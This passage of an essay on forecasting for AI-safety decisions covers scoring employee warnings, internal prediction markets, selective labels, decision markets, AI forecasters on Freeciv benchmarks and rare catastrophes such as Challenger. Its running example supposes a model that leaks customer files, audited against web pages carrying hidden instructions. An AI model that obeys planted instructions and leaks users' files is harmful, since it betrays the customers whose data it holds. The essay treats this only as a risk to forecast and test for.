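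Most studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen review found exaggeration, and the evidence was clearest in analysts' forecasts of company earnings. Some economists doubted that the exaggeration was statistically significant, because forecasters tend to make the same errors at the same time. Overconfidence would also produce exaggerated forecasts, so comparing signed forecasts with anonymous ones from the same people would better test whether reputation is the cause. Anonymity may not prevent exaggeration, however. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a 1997 analysis that found forecasters in an anonymous survey faced much the same incentives as those who signed their names.

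### Easy questions and outcomes people control

People can still write easy questions even if skipped questions are filled in. A manager could propose ten questions about failures that almost never happen and answer 1% to all of them. Someone who beats the AI forecaster on questions they wrote or chose, but not on the ones everyone had to answer, may be doing this. The company can base weights only on the required questions and have someone who makes no forecasts choose those questions.

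Timing can distort answers too. "Will the security team confirm a leak by 31 May?" could resolve as yes in April but can't resolve as no until the end of May. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that someone who prefers earlier rewards will lean toward the answer that can settle sooner. The company can remove this incentive by releasing all the scores at the deadline.

A more serious problem is that employees, unlike weather forecasters, can often change the outcome. If Ben forecast a 5% chance of an incident and sits on the team that confirms incidents, he may be slow to confirm one. If Ana forecasts a 70% chance of a leak and then quietly fixes the flaw, her Brier score on the question will probably be 0.49, when it would have been 0.09 if she had let the leak happen. To avoid penalizing her for the repair, the company should void the question for anyone whose own work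 changed the answer, and credit the repair separately. To catch biased rulings like Ben's, it can have outsiders recheck a sample of resolved questions. If the rulings they dispute tend to favor the people who made them, the company needs different judges.

### Who stops speaking up

A scoring system may also discourage people from giving warnings at all. Most people will have middling records, and someone with a middling record may decide that a warning they're unsure about isn't worth the risk of looking foolish.

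For a 2003 study, Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively. A published score of employees' past predictions could make that fear worse.

Scoring could also give managers a respectable excuse for ignoring or punishing a critic if her forecasts were below average. In 2010, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of fraud cases at large American companies. Among the employees who had exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These were unusually bitter cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how managers respond to everyday safety warnings.

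None of this research involved scored forecasts, so it can't show how large the chilling effect would be. The best response to this concern is that critics aren't protected without scoring either, because organizations already favor rank, confidence and repetition. A good record gives a critic evidence to cite when disagreeing with someone more senior. But that helps only the few people with clearly good records, while the chilling effect could reach everyone else.

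The company can keep much of the benefit of scoring by separating warnings from forecasts. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that can take away their licenses. The regulator also usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The company could likewise accept warnings without a probability and never score them. It could show people only their own scores and forbid anyone to cite a score as a reason for closing a warning. It would lose little by keeping the ranking of its middling forecasters private, since it probably can't tell them apart.

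Counting warnings is a poor way to check whether people are withholding them, because a drop could mean that the models are safer or that the staff are more afraid to speak up. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson expected better-run teams to make fewer medication errors but found that they reported more, apparently because their members felt safer admitting mistakes. The company would learn more by introducing scores in some teams before others and comparing the teams. After each incident, it could also have an outsider ask whether anyone had seen the problem coming and kept quiet.

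The company can check whether managers are using scores to dismiss critics by having an engineer test a random sample of the warnings that managers closed without a test. If warnings from low scorers are right as often as those from high scorers, but managers close far more of them, the scores are doing harm.

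## Prediction markets inside firms

A company can also let its staff bet on the answers in an internal prediction market, usually with play money. Suppose a contract pays one token if a model leaks a customer's file and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a leak has a 30% chance should buy the contract below 0.30 tokens and sell it above that. The price therefore serves as a forecast. Nobody has to set weights, because people who bet well end up with more tokens to bet.

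### One trade, step by step

In some markets employees trade with one another, as on a stock exchange. This works badly when few people take part, since a buyer may find no seller. Many firms instead use an *automated market maker*, a program that always offers to trade and moves its price after each purchase or sale. A common version uses a formula by the economist Robin Hanson. When someone buys contracts and pushes the price from *old* to *new*,

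contracts bought = *b* × (ln(new / (1 − new)) − ln(old / (1 − old)))

cost = *b* × ln((1 − old) / (1 − new))

The company chooses *b*. The larger it is, the more a trader has to spend to move the price.

Suppose Ana's company sets *b* at 100 and opens the market at 10%. Ana believes the chance of a leak is 30%, so she buys until the price reaches 30%, which gets her 135 contracts for 25 tokens. She makes a profit of 110 tokens if a file leaks and loses the 25 if none does, so she expects to gain about 15 tokens on average. If she kept buying until the price reached 50%, she could expect only 7, because she would be paying more for the last contracts than she thinks they are worth.

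Her profit or loss is 100 times the difference between the log scores of her 30% and the 10% market price she found. A market of this kind is a log-score contest in which each trader tries to beat the previous price. The company funds the winnings, but it can't lose more than 230 tokens on this question, however much people trade.

### How money becomes weight

Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each and bet against each other on whether a file will leak. Ana believes the chance is 30%, and Ben believes it is 10%. Both follow the Kelly rule, which means betting the share of their money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. The price will settle at 20%, the average of their beliefs weighted by their money. If a file leaks, Ana will have 150 tokens and Ben 50, so the next time they hold the same two beliefs, the price will be 25%. If no file leaks, the next price will be about 19%.

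Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland's *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* cites a 2012 proof that a market of such bettors learns as if it followed Bayes' rule. Its weights are the same as log-score weights at a rate of 1, so it can also let one lucky person dominate too soon.

Real markets only roughly resemble this. In its first market, Google gave every trader the same amount of new play money each quarter, so nobody could carry over winnings. Past success still counted, because people who had done well kept trading and people who had done badly tended to stop. Google's second market makes the weighting explicit by letting successful forecasters place larger bets.

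### Three firms' markets

The best evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, who studied markets at Google, Ford and a firm they call Firm X. A working version, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), identifies the third firm as Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. It gives these details:

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
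| Period | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Trades | 70,706 | 9,258 | 12,655 |
| Who could trade | All staff | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
| Main topics | Company goals, outside news, fun | Weekly car sales, new features | Prices, the economy, politics |
| Market maker | None | Automated | Automated |
| Rewards | $10,000 in prizes a quarter | A few $100 gift cards | Publicity for the best traders |

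Ford's markets had the hardest test, because the company already employed experts to forecast sales. Over 13 weeks and six vehicle lines, the market's mean squared error was about 25% lower than the experts'. With only 78 forecasts to compare, the p-value was 0.104, so a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate. The experts also knew things that the traders didn't, since the combination of forecasts that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the experts 0.38.

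The markets' advantage was statistically clearer at Google (27% lower error) and Koch (8% or 9%), but the forecasts they were compared with were weaker. At both firms, Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared prices with the ranges an in-house expert had chosen when setting up each question. The experts may not have tried very hard, and the traders could see those ranges before they bet.

Prices at Google and Koch were fairly well calibrated, as were Ford's sales forecasts, but Ford's market on new features was not. Traders in that market predicted whether a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would interest enough people in a focus group, and they greatly overestimated the chances of features that had mixed support from staff. The market ran for only about two weeks in that form, so traders had little time to learn from their mistakes.

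### Optimism about the firm's own work

Traders in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company, according to *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008). On questions with two possible outcomes, one of them better for Google, the better outcome traded at 46% on average but happened only about 20% of the time. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, since Google's share price more than tripled over the same period.

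Traders' optimism bias was strongest on whether projects would finish on time, which they and their colleagues controlled. The bias there was about 24 percentage points in the later study. Traders showed no clear optimism about demand for Google's products and were slightly pessimistic about outside news.

New employees were especially optimistic. Most had come straight from university, and they may have mistaken official targets for forecasts. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and also tended to be optimistic. Some of them may have wanted to impress management. But optimism also rose for a day or so after Google's share price rose, which looks more like a change of mood than a strategy.

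Other traders gradually corrected the prices. Traders with high past returns and engineers at headquarters who had been at the company longer tended to bet against the optimistic outcome, and they made money doing so. By the end of the two and a half years, the bias had essentially disappeared.

A company that runs a market on its own safety failures should expect the market to underestimate the chance of failure, at least at first. In Google's two-outcome markets, the worse result traded at about 54% and happened about 80% of the time. If the odds were off by the same factor for rarer events, which nobody has shown, a leak priced at 5% would have a 15% chance of happening. The bias may also take longer to correct than it did at Google, where traders had hundreds of questions to learn from and many well-informed colleagues outside each project were free to bet against the team. A safety market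 might have few questions and few such outsiders.

The number of traders can also overstate how many separate opinions the price reflects. Cowgill and colleagues found that traders who sat within a few feet of one another tended to make the same bets. Traders on different floors of the same building agreed no more than those in different cities. If a whole safety team sits together, ten traders' bets may reflect one member's opinion.

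### Markets that contradicted the managers

Two early cases created much of the enthusiasm for these markets. A 2004 review by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, quoted by Yagudin and colleagues, summarizes both. At Hewlett-Packard, a market run with researchers from Caltech forecast printer sales more accurately than the company's own process. At Siemens, traders were sure that a software project would miss its deadline while the official planning tools still showed it could be met. Both markets used real money and had between 20 and 60 traders.

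The Siemens case is the closer of the two to a safety warning, because staff apparently knew something that the official plan left out. But it covers only one question, and anyone who assumes every software project will be late will often be right. Google's traders were too optimistic about deadlines for years. People tell a story like the Siemens one about Microsoft, which also ran markets on project deadlines, but the evidence is anecdotal.

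Google has a better-documented example of managers responding to a price. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to meet its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project, and traders had bet heavily against success. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing" and announced that Google had changed its plans for the new team and the kind of candidate it wanted. It met the goal that quarter.

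Ford said in 2011 that trading in its features market had helped it decide against a vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier.

### Why most of them closed or stayed marginal

Dozens of large firms have tried internal markets, and few have kept them. In a 2021 report for the lending company Upstart, Yagudin and colleagues advised against starting one, except for limited uses. They were much more confident that firms don't adopt these markets than they were about why.

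Thin trading is one candidate. Of 6,425 Google employees with an account, fewer than a quarter ever made a trade, and one person's trading robot took part in about half of all trades. Ford's traders averaged about ten trades each. Still, more trading may help less than people assume. In Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), Dan Schwarz, who created Google's second market, analyzed thousands of questions on the public betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket. Heavier trading went with better accuracy on questions that stayed open for at least 90 days, but he found no significant relationship for shorter ones. (Even a quiet market on those sites may attract more money than a company's whole prize budget.)

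The law keeps firms from running markets on some of the most valuable questions. In an interview quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, explained that if a few people know about a planned acquisition, a market on whether it will go through would be useful, but everyone who saw the price would then hold inside information about the company's shares. Google ran markets on more than 60% of its quarterly goals but left out those that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue. A listed AI company could face the same problem with a market on whether its main product has a dangerous flaw.

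These markets also make managers uncomfortable. Hanson, who has promoted them for decades, thinks they are too politically disruptive. In Yagudin and colleagues' summary of his view, the markets expose hypocrisy and take away excuses. A manager whose project fails can usually say that nobody could have known, but that is much harder when the company's home page has for months shown a market price of 15% for success.

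Some cases fit Hanson's account well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers had a market closed or restricted after its prices pointed to trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. Fortune's *How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (2010) describes a trial that the software firm Crowdcast ran for a manufacturer of household lubricant. The market beat the manufacturer's official forecasts on every measure, but Crowdcast didn't win the contract.

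Managers may have better motives than saving face. They might already know about the problem and see no benefit in telling the whole staff. Optimism can also make people work harder, so a company might lose some of that effort by correcting it.

#### Google's second attempt

Hanson's explanation fits Google less well. Google's first market faded after the people who ran it left. Employees started another in 2020, and *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) reports more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 staff. Anyone can propose a question, and moderators tighten the wording. The forecasts were fairly accurate on the first 200 questions about probabilities.

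This market had plenty of traders and decent forecasts, and the company tolerated it, but the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no sign that executives were paying much attention to it. Its most popular use was predicting when everyone would have to return to the office.

Schwarz now thinks the main shortage is of people who want forecasts. He points out that Metaculus, which isn't a market, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts with little effect on institutions. If he is right, a company has to decide beforehand what it will do at a given probability, as Ana's company did with its 20% threshold. Choosing a better mechanism won't solve the problem, and a poll needs that rule as much as a market does.

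### Betting on employers' secrets

Public prediction markets have made confidential information about AI companies worth money. The Information reported that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. OpenAI fired an employee who, it said, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a Wired report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets.

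Other employers have set rules on prediction markets. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) describes a filing in which Apple restricted its employees' participation. Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*, reports that at least half of the biggest US banks, those regulators consider important to the whole financial system, limit employees' personal bets on these markets.

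The law is less settled than the company rules. In May 2026, US authorities arrested a Google security engineer. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026), they accuse him of using inside information to bet on what people were searching for. Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case* calls the allegations novel. In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges.

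An internal market adds to this problem because its prices are inside information. If staff at Ana's company put a 60% chance on a delayed release, any of them could bet on the delay at Polymarket. The company's rules should explicitly cover internal forecasts, whether they come from a market or a poll.

Public markets could also cover safety itself, for instance whether an AI company will disclose a serious incident by the end of the year. They would provide a running estimate that the company doesn't control. But employees, who are best able to set an accurate price, would break their employer's rules by trading on what they know. The price would mostly reflect outsiders' guesses without their trades, but if they did trade, somebody might make money by causing an incident or choosing when to reveal one. The outcome would also depend partly on how much the company chooses to disclose, as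 with the AI Digest question about OpenAI's risk levels.

### Markets or polls for safety questions

In the geopolitical tournament described earlier, markets beat a plain average of polls but lost to weighted polls of teams. Polls have a further advantage on safety questions, mainly because so few people hold the relevant information.

Suppose only Ana and Carla have seen the test results that point to a leak, and both believe its probability is 30%. Ana reaches the market first, moves the price from 10% to 30%, and can expect to gain 15 tokens. Carla arrives an hour later and has nothing to gain by trading. Judged by profits, only Ana would appear to have insight, although the two differed only in when they arrived. If both had answered a private poll instead, they would get the same score.

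Market traders can also ignore any question, so the only person who understands a flaw may never look at the question about it. A poll can send the question to that person. Yagudin and colleagues cite a review of laboratory markets which found that prices reflect public information much better than private information. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to learn what one engineer knows.

A small market is also easier to manipulate. If the price is 30% and 30% is right, Ben can force it down to 10% at an expected loss of 15 tokens, a small amount of play money to lose for a release he wants. Traders who profit by correcting a wrong price can counter this, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that they have done so in several apparent cases of manipulation on public markets. Laboratory results are more mixed. This defense depends on other traders knowing that the price is wrong, and here only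 Ana and Carla do.

A prediction market on safety failures pays people when something terrible happens, which looks perverse even if the sums are small. An engineer who holds contracts that pay out if there is a leak loses money by fixing the flaw that would cause it. Scored polls have a milder version of this problem, because a forecaster's score also suffers if she predicts a leak and then prevents it. But a poll allows each person only one forecast per question, whereas a trader can increase her stake by buying more contracts. The company could bar the project team from trading, but the market would then lose the traders who know most about the project.

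Even a perfectly accurate market price doesn't show the company the reasons behind it. If the price jumps from 10% to 30%, the release committee learns that somebody is worried but not why. In a poll, the committee could read the respondents' explanations.

Markets update at any hour without anyone sending out a form, and some people enjoy them. The manager who started Koch's market also wanted his colleagues to stop saying flatly that something would or wouldn't happen, and he believed trading improved the rest of their work. A company could reasonably run a market on launch dates, customer numbers and routine test results, where many employees know a little and nobody minds a colleague winning. To predict whether a model will hurt someone, it should use a scored poll and make sure Ana and Carla both get the form.

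## Warnings that were acted on

If an organization acts on a warning and prevents the harm, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Ordinary scoring then makes the person who gave the warning look like an alarmist.

Suppose Ana gives each of 20 risks a 50% chance of happening, and she is right that about ten would happen if nobody acted. Ben gives each a 5% chance. The company acts on all 20 warnings and removes nine-tenths of the danger, so only one event happens.

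| What the company does | Events | Ana's Brier score | Ben's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the warnings | 10 | 0.25 | 0.4525 |
| Acts on them | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

Ben's score in the second row is (1 × 0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) / 20. Ana's warnings prevented about nine incidents, but Ben now has a much better record. If the company used log-score weights at a rate of 1, Ben would get nearly 20,000 times Ana's weight. The company would then stop listening to her, and her record would recover only as the incidents she predicted began to happen.

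Ben may not have been wrong either. If he expected the company to act, 5% was an excellent forecast. He and Ana were answering different questions, because nobody had specified what they should assume the company would do.

Hospitals have the same problem with software that predicts which patients will get worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts which patients with sepsis are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone and the treatment works, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The models that lead to the most successful treatment can therefore look the least accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly finds that a model may be helping if it gets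 worse at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones after a hospital adopts it.

Forecasts can also make themselves come true. In another of Balcarcel's examples, a hospital reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model gives a stem-cell transplant patient 9%, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. Once engineers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts 0%. Similarly, a company could cause a safety project to fail by taking away its engineers after a pessimistic forecast, and the forecaster would then earn a good score.

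### Why leaving out those warnings doesn't help

The company could void every question about a risk it acted on, but Ana's record would then consist only of the warnings that managers rejected. Suppose engineers briefly review her 20 warnings, and the company acts on the 12 most convincing, which include nine of the ten real dangers. Only one of the other eight events she warned about happens. Ana scores 0.25 on those eight and Ben scores 0.115, so he still looks better. If the company had chosen the 12 at random, about four of the remaining eight events would have happened, and Ben would have scored about 0.45.

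Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, which arises when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes an outcome. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of a court, which learns whether a defendant will miss the trial only if a judge releases that defendant beforehand. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem, *verification bias*, which occurs when doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for evaluating a new way of deciding come from the old one.

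If the company records how convincing each warning looked, it can compare the warnings it acted on with similar ones it ignored. This works less well if managers knew things they didn't record, a difficulty that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) highlights. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual corrections assume every case had some chance of being observed, which is rarely reasonable. If the company always acts on the most convincing warnings, it has no similar ignored warnings to compare them with.

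### Forecasts for each option

The easiest but weakest remedy is to ask for a forecast conditional on each option. Ana might give a 50% chance of a leak if the company ships the model unchanged and 5% if it fixes the model first. The company fixes it, scores the second forecast and voids the first. If there were one leak over 20 such questions, Ana would score 0.0475, the same as Ben if he said 5% for both options. Ana is no longer penalized when the company acts on her warning, but she gains no advantage over Ben either, because the company never scores the forecasts on which they disagreed.

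Comparing the two forecasts can also lead the company to the wrong decision. Suppose half of its new models have a hidden flaw, and an extra month of work halves the chance of a leak from any model. The release committee has seen test results that the forecasters haven't, and it ships 90% of the sound models immediately and delays 90% of the flawed ones.

| | Flawed model | Sound model | Leaks among models the committee treats this way | Leaks if it treated every model this way |
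|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 40% | 2% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Delay a month | 20% | 1% | 18.1% | 10.5% |

Forecasts of a 5.8% chance of a leak if the company ships and 18.1% if it delays would be perfectly calibrated, but they make delaying look three times as dangerous as shipping, when it halves the danger. The delayed models leak more often because the committee delays the flawed ones. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a leak *given that* the company delays, but the committee needs the probability of a leak if it *makes* the company delay.

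This confusion is the main objection to *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders bet on the outcome of each option, and the organization chooses the option with the best price and cancels the bets on the others. Hanson acknowledged in 2013 that prices can mislead when the decision-makers know something the traders don't.

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if prices alone determine the choice. In one example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay its bettors if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin. A trader should pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads, because if other traders find out that B always lands tails,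 its price will drop and everyone who bet on it will get a refund.

Hanson replied that prices will settle on whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision-makers should use that estimate. One reader pointed out that the refund argument works only for bids that don't cause the organizer to choose the coin. That may limit the damage in a busy market, but not in the leak example, where the committee has private test results. Before forecasters give their final answers, the company can show them everything the committee has seen, which removes most of that problem.

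Voiding predictions about the option not taken also rewards lying. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. An expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the market's wind forecast was already right. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. Chen and her coauthors credit the basic insight to Othman and Sandholm (2010).

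In a safety decision, the same incentive can lead someone to understate a danger. Suppose Ana's colleagues all give a 10% chance of a leak if the model ships, and Ana believes it is 60%. They all agree on the risk if the release is delayed, and the company will delay it if Ana's forecast is above 20%. If she says 60%, the company delays the release and voids the question about shipping, so she gains nothing over her colleagues. If she says 19%, the model ships, and she can expect to beat them by about 0.08 Brier points.

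### Questions with an answer either way

A stronger remedy is to ask forecasters about something the company will learn whatever it decides. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast an intermediate result and basing the decision on those forecasts. Before the release decision, Ana's company could ask whether the model will send out a file at least five times in an audit of 500 web pages with hidden instructions. If the company ran such an audit for each of the 20 risks and found ten flaws, Ana's forecasts of 50% would score 0.25, and Ben would score 0.4525 if he still said 5%. Those scores would stand even if the company then fixed every flaw and no customer was ever harmed.

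The company has to run the audit regardless of the forecasts, because auditing only the models that someone is worried about would bring back verification bias. The audit also doesn't test whether Ana can predict which findings will lead to real thefts. She may be poor at that even if she is very good at predicting what auditors will find.

The company can test more of that judgment by trying the rejected option where it can't hurt anyone. Carla's first question, for example, involves testing the new reward on a small model. The company can also take a full-size model it decided not to release and run it on recorded conversations, as OpenAI does with models before releasing them. These tests give some evidence about the rejected option, but a small model may not share a larger one's faults, and recorded conversations provide little information about rare failures.

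### Letting chance decide

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Otherwise, forecasters have no reason to be accurate about an option that the company will never try. Once every option has a chance, the company can restore honest incentives by dividing each score by the probability of the option it took:

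adjusted score = ordinary score / probability of choosing that option

Suppose the company responds to Ana's 60% forecast by delaying with 95% probability and shipping with 5% probability. If it ships, her lead over her colleagues is multiplied by 20. She can now expect to beat them by 0.25 points if she is honest, but still only by 0.08 if she says 19%. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be chosen, and those less likely to be chosen count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

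The drawback is that one time in 20, the company would ship a model that it thinks will probably leak. It could cut the chance to one in 1,000, but then Ana's score would count 1,000 times whenever the company did ship, and that one result would outweigh the rest of her record. Staff might also doubt that the company would ever ship such a model.

Random choice makes sense for small matters, and a company with many customers can apply it to individual customers rather than to a whole release. Suppose Ana says that a new confirmation step will cut the number of emails sent to the wrong colleague from 50 to 5 per 100,000 sessions. The company can give the step to a random half of its customers. If she is right, it should see about ten mistakes without the step and one with it after 20,000 sessions in each group, so it can score both of her forecasts. Because chance decides who gets the step,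 the comparison avoids the confusion in the leak example. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend similar trials in which some hospital units use a prediction model and others don't, but they warn that trials can be slow, expensive or unethical. For example, it would be wrong to expose customers to theft just to find out whose prediction was right.

Chen and colleagues also offer a method without randomness, in which one expert recommends an option and receives a share of the resulting profit. This could improve a single decision, but it works with only one expert and produces no forecasts for the rejected options.

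### AI forecasters and replayable worlds

AI forecasters could help by estimating what would have happened under the option not taken. Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a service that forecasts both scenarios together to keep the forecasts consistent. AI forecasters have done well on ordinary questions but may do worse on conditional ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to in November thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on such questions and would improve gradually.

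Researchers can check a forecast about the option not taken only if they can run the same world twice. IARPA proposed doing this in 2017 by having forecasters read reports of computer-played games of *Civilization*, in which rival societies build cities and fight wars. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) use Freeciv, a free version of the game. They copy a saved game, make one change, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and play on to see what happens.

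A larger study by Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 AI models and replayed each saved position 1,000 times to measure the true probabilities. In Freeciv, the models made a forecast, were given one fact about what happened later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move them, so on average the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. No model beat a baseline that used only the base rate from other games.

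Much of that error came from poor starting forecasts, so the result is weaker evidence about conditional reasoning than it seems. The researchers also asked for the lowest available reasoning setting, which may have reduced the models' performance.

Those questions were about observed facts. When the researchers asked about an action, vaccinating part of the population in a simulated epidemic, all 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. The effects of a vaccine are much better understood than the effects of most decisions about AI models.

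*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested actions in Freeciv itself by comparing altered saved games with unaltered copies, and the results were worse. Most of the 11 AI models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but in the main setting all 11 estimated the sizes so badly that predicting no effect would have been more accurate. Even when the models got the direction right, 17% to 35% of their predictions were more than twice the true effect. They also reacted about as strongly to *placebo* changes, which should make almost no difference, as to real ones. One model did much better with tools and a manual of the game's rules and patterns, which suggests that lack of knowledge was part of the problem. Newer models have since overtaken the strongest ones tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

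For now, a company shouldn't use an AI's estimate of what would have happened to settle whether Ana was right. But it can copy the researchers' methods. It could build a simulated office with invented customers and files, and run its model there 1,000 times with the fix and 1,000 times without it. It could then score both of Ana's forecasts, at least for the simulated office. It could also ask staff and AI forecasters about a placebo, such as renaming a settings file, to find out who predicts a large effect from any change they are asked about.

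## Rare catastrophes

Even if a company ignored every warning and watched what happened, the results would teach it little about the worst dangers. Suppose Ana thinks each release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and Ben thinks 0.1%. If Ana is right, the sample-size formula gives an average of about 213 independent releases before the odds in her favor reach 20 to 1. At four releases a year, that would take 53 years, and the company would have to survive about two catastrophes. Even if Ana is right, there is a 12% chance that all 213 releases would pass without a catastrophe, in which case the results would favor Ben by about 7 to 1.

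### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report, that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

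The Shuttle had flown safely 24 times before. If NASA had scored the two extreme forecasts on every flight, the results would have been:

| | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | 78.6% | 99.98% |
| Total log score after 24 flights | −0.24 | −0.0002 |
| Total log score after the Challenger flight | −4.85 | −11.51 |
| Brier score after the Challenger flight | 0.0393 | 0.0400 |

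The 24 safe flights favored the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.3, so a scoreboard would have wrongly ranked the managers slightly ahead until the day of the disaster. The loss then favored the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000.

The harm from this would depend on how NASA used the scores. With log-score weights at a rate of 1, the engineers would still have had 44% of the weight after 24 flights, and the pooled forecast would have been about 1 in 227, far closer to the engineers' figure than to the managers'. The danger would have come from listening only to whoever ranked highest.

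As with other very small risks, the Brier score barely separates the two forecasts, even after the disaster. The log score does separate them, but the 0.1% floor that seemed sensible for ordinary staff forecasts would have reduced the engineers' advantage from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. One in a million would be a better floor for questions about catastrophes.

People tell this story because the Shuttle exploded, so it is also an instance of the forecaster's dilemma. Presumably other engineers said 1 in 100 about machines that never failed, but people rarely write about them. The Shuttle's later history is better evidence. By the time it retired in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

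Engineers also disagreed with each other. Feynman reports that the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 10,000 and NASA's engineers estimated it at 1 in 300, while an independent consulting engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A rule of always believing the engineers would have left NASA choosing between estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

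### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the largest attempt to connect track records with views about catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median answers to the two gravest questions. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

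| By 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |

The groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Few people changed their minds, although the organizers paid for successful persuasion.

Track records have so far done little to settle the disagreement between superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of its tournament's questions. These covered AI tests, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put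 them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation better than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

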